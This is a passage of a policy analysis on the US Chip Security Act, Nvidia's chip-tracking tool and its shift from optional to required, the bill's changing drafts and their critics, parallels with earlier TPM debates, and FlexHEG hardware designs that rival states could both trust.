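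Buyers also had to take Nvidia's word for what was in its chips. The H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate covers cryptography and would not show whether the chip has a kill switch. In its post, Nvidia recommends independent validation. A published specification with an outside evaluation would make its denial of a kill switch easier to believe, but Nvidia could still add a restriction in a later update.

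### From a customer tool to a committee vote

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. The company did not say whether it would use the tool against smuggling.

The industry still opposed a legal requirement. On 3 March 2026, SIA (2026) rejected blanket mandates for features it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It feared that rushing them into law would damage trust in American chips worldwide.

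New prosecutions helped the bill's supporters. Asianet Newsable reported that the Justice Department had charged three people that month with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. In a letter published on 20 March, Senator Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor in the House, asked Commerce to start on some of the bill's measures before it became law (Cotton's office, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). Six days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that a country exporting advanced AI chips had to be confident that they would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

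The law would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million by 2031, enough for ten additional staff at Commerce. Those staff would also have to write the rules, process applications and prepare reports, so they could not inspect many data centres. The estimate excludes Nvidia's cost of adding and running the checks. The office did not count new conditions on export licences as a burden imposed by law, because nobody has a right to a licence.

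In September, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that timing signals were the cheapest of the bill's options. Infobae reported this second-hand from an MIT Technology Review article, which also called timing signals the hardest option to evade. If both judgments are right, exporters have little reason to prefer inspections, except that foreign customers may find timing signals more intrusive.

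Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could certainly do what the bill required, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. In early October, the company said the diversion of controlled American chips amounted to very little compared with the computing capacity China already had.

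### Nvidia begins to require tracking

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool supports Commerce Department audits by verifying which chips a company has and where they are. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as a single leading AI developer might use.

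Congress was about to question Nvidia over how its chips had reached China, and US authorities were criminally investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that says it obeys the export rules. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried a Reuters report, described the announcement as a notable change for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

Nvidia's tool thus went from optional to compulsory for some customers within a year. With the TPM, thirteen years passed between the Trusted Computing Group's promise to ship it switched off and Microsoft's rule that it must be on in new PCs. Nvidia moved faster because it needed no new hardware and no agreement with competitors. But nobody outside Nvidia had published a test of whether an owner with physical access could deceive the tool.

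On 4 December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the act's text had changed little. Congress had not yet published or passed the defence bill, but the act's chances were good because Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century.

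Another measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. The ban would address that doubt, but designing and certifying new security hardware would take several years, longer than the ban's 18-month minimum.

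### What the bill would require

In June 2026, Huizenga offered a version for the defence bill that is considerably looser than the original (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What would satisfy it | Location verification on the chip | Inspections, signed statements, timing signals or another method Commerce accepts |
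| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Commerce may require them |
| Further features after a study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Study of workload checks and of altering stolen chips | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Technical standard or security certificate | None named | None named |

The largest change is in the second row. A U.S. House redraft from July 2025 had already added inspections and signed statements by American companies. Under the June text, a chip with no governance feature could satisfy the law if an American company kept secure control of it and regularly confirmed that it was accounted for. Commerce could demand different methods in different countries. It could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage, but only after trying its other export powers and giving Congress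 a detailed justification.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complained that the deadlines had become too long. If the president signed the law in December 2026, the first checks would be compulsory by December 2027. The study of improvements would be due a year later, and the improvements might not be compulsory until December 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also noted that the inspections only have to be "periodic". A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, so surprise visits would be better.

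#### Standards and certification

The Senate bill's full title directs Commerce to issue standards, but neither version names a technical standard, a laboratory or a security grade. Commerce would decide what counts as reliable. The June text gives it 210 days to assess the possible methods, consult industry and outside experts, and report to Congress. This meets part of the trade groups' request for a review. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that there is also no system for accrediting the independent auditors who might do the inspections.

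Both versions require an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the checks on a large scale, which is the right thing to estimate for a buyer with 10,000 chips. Under the June timetable, though, the estimate may come a year after the first checks become compulsory.

The first requirement is limited to techniques that are practical when the law takes effect, and the June text does not direct Commerce to order a location check that needs new hardware. Timing signals would therefore have to rely on the keys and firmware protection of existing chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* presents the freedom to choose a method as an advantage, because chip makers could use whatever is already feasible. That freedom should make the checks quicker to introduce, but it gives Nvidia no reason to build a module that can resist its owner, and a competitor could meet the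 same rule with a weaker method.

A weak location check can still be useful because, IAPS argues, it only needs to make evasion more expensive. Smugglers who now relabel boxes would have to learn how to extract keys or feed false data to the firmware. The benefit would mostly disappear once someone sold them a cheap way to do this.

#### Disabling chips

Neither version orders anyone to disable a chip. Under one clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a feature that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, relies on this clause in *The Chip Security Act* to claim that the text explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause prevents the act from being read as requiring kill switches, but it does not prohibit Commerce from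 requiring them under some other power, or Nvidia from adding them.

According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before going online. The bill would be stricter than the Chip Security Act, which would only reveal that a chip had gone missing, and would bring back the operating licence three years after Castro's objection.

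### The arguments of 2002–2005 return

Stallman asked whom a computer should obey as a challenge to an alliance of large computer companies. By 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was asking much the same question, while campaigners worried about AI were defending outside checks on the owner. Nvidia's parking brake analogy and Anderson's image of a red button that turns off China's PCs express the same fear, that someone other than the owner could disable the hardware.

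Supporters can fairly reply that no American president is known to have turned off anyone's PC. They can also repeat Safford's 2002 complaint that critics blamed the TPM for things it could not do. A location check doesn't stop a chip or read its data, and Nvidia's post is mostly about a kill switch that the bill doesn't require.

The critics can point to the abandoned promise that owners would opt in to the TPM. The first Chip Security Act also proposed a study of workload checks and of altering stolen chips, and one of its sponsors now wants licences. A foreign buyer could reasonably see the location check as a first step. But Congress softened its drafts as companies objected, so further steps are not inevitable.

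The two disputes produced opposite predictions about competition. Schoen expected attestation to protect dominant companies, because banks and websites would not bother to approve smaller rivals' software. Opponents of the Chip Security Act expect it to hurt the dominant company by sending customers to Huawei. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and volume, so few buyers could switch then without a loss. The risk of customers switching would grow as Chinese chips improved.

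The case for checking the owner is stronger than it was in 2003. Schoen was defending people who wanted to use another browser on a machine they had bought, which harmed nobody. A company that buys AI chips under an export licence has accepted conditions on where they go, and there is good evidence that some buyers break them. The check would still apply to every buyer, including the many who obey the rules, and a foreign government might object to an American agency keeping a list of its country's data centres. The June text allows but does not require Commerce to create such a register. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify compliance with a future treaty.

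### A design that rival states could trust

The Chip Security Act relies on one government setting the rules and foreign buyers accepting them. A treaty between the United States and China would need hardware that both countries trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how an international body could choose a design for FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure whose guarantee processor checks an accelerator's work against agreed rules.

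The cheapest option would be to review an existing design. But commercial security hardware is usually designed to resist weaker attackers, and its makers are under pressure to release new chips quickly. The design may also be too closely tied to one company's processor for others to copy. Aarne and Petrie think that open designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan would avoid many of these problems. Reviewers could then demand a reason for every design choice, which would help because a weakness may be hard to recognise in the finished product. People have long suspected, for example, that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, secretly put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards.

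A very suspicious state might insist on designing the hardware jointly from the start. Each side would have to justify its design choices to the other, which would make it harder to hide a back door. This would take longer, but it may be necessary for the tamper-detecting enclosure, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a processor's logic is correct but have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will detect drilling.

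If the two sides can't work together at all, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification and put both in every device. Suppose a training run used 3 × 10^26 operations, and a secret command makes the American processor report 8 × 10^25. The Chinese processor still reports 3 × 10^26, so the device locks because the reports don't match. China wrote its own standard instead of relying on the TPM, and this arrangement would be like putting a TPM and its Chinese counterpart in one computer and requiring them to agree. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the result as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

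The component that compares the two reports also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They expect duplicating the security hardware to be affordable if it raises that hardware's share of the cost from, say, 5 per cent to 10.

Requiring a match prevents one side from hiding a violation, but it lets either side stop the device. Accidental faults would also lock accelerators about twice as often, because the failure of either processor is enough. Someone whom both blocs trusted would have to repair the locked accelerators.

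A cheaper arrangement would have each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips. The Americans would try to make the Chinese chips' enclosures hard to open, and the Chinese would do the same for the American chips. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because if it enforced operating licences, the bloc that built it could hide a flaw in the licence check and exploit the flaw to restrict the other's chips.
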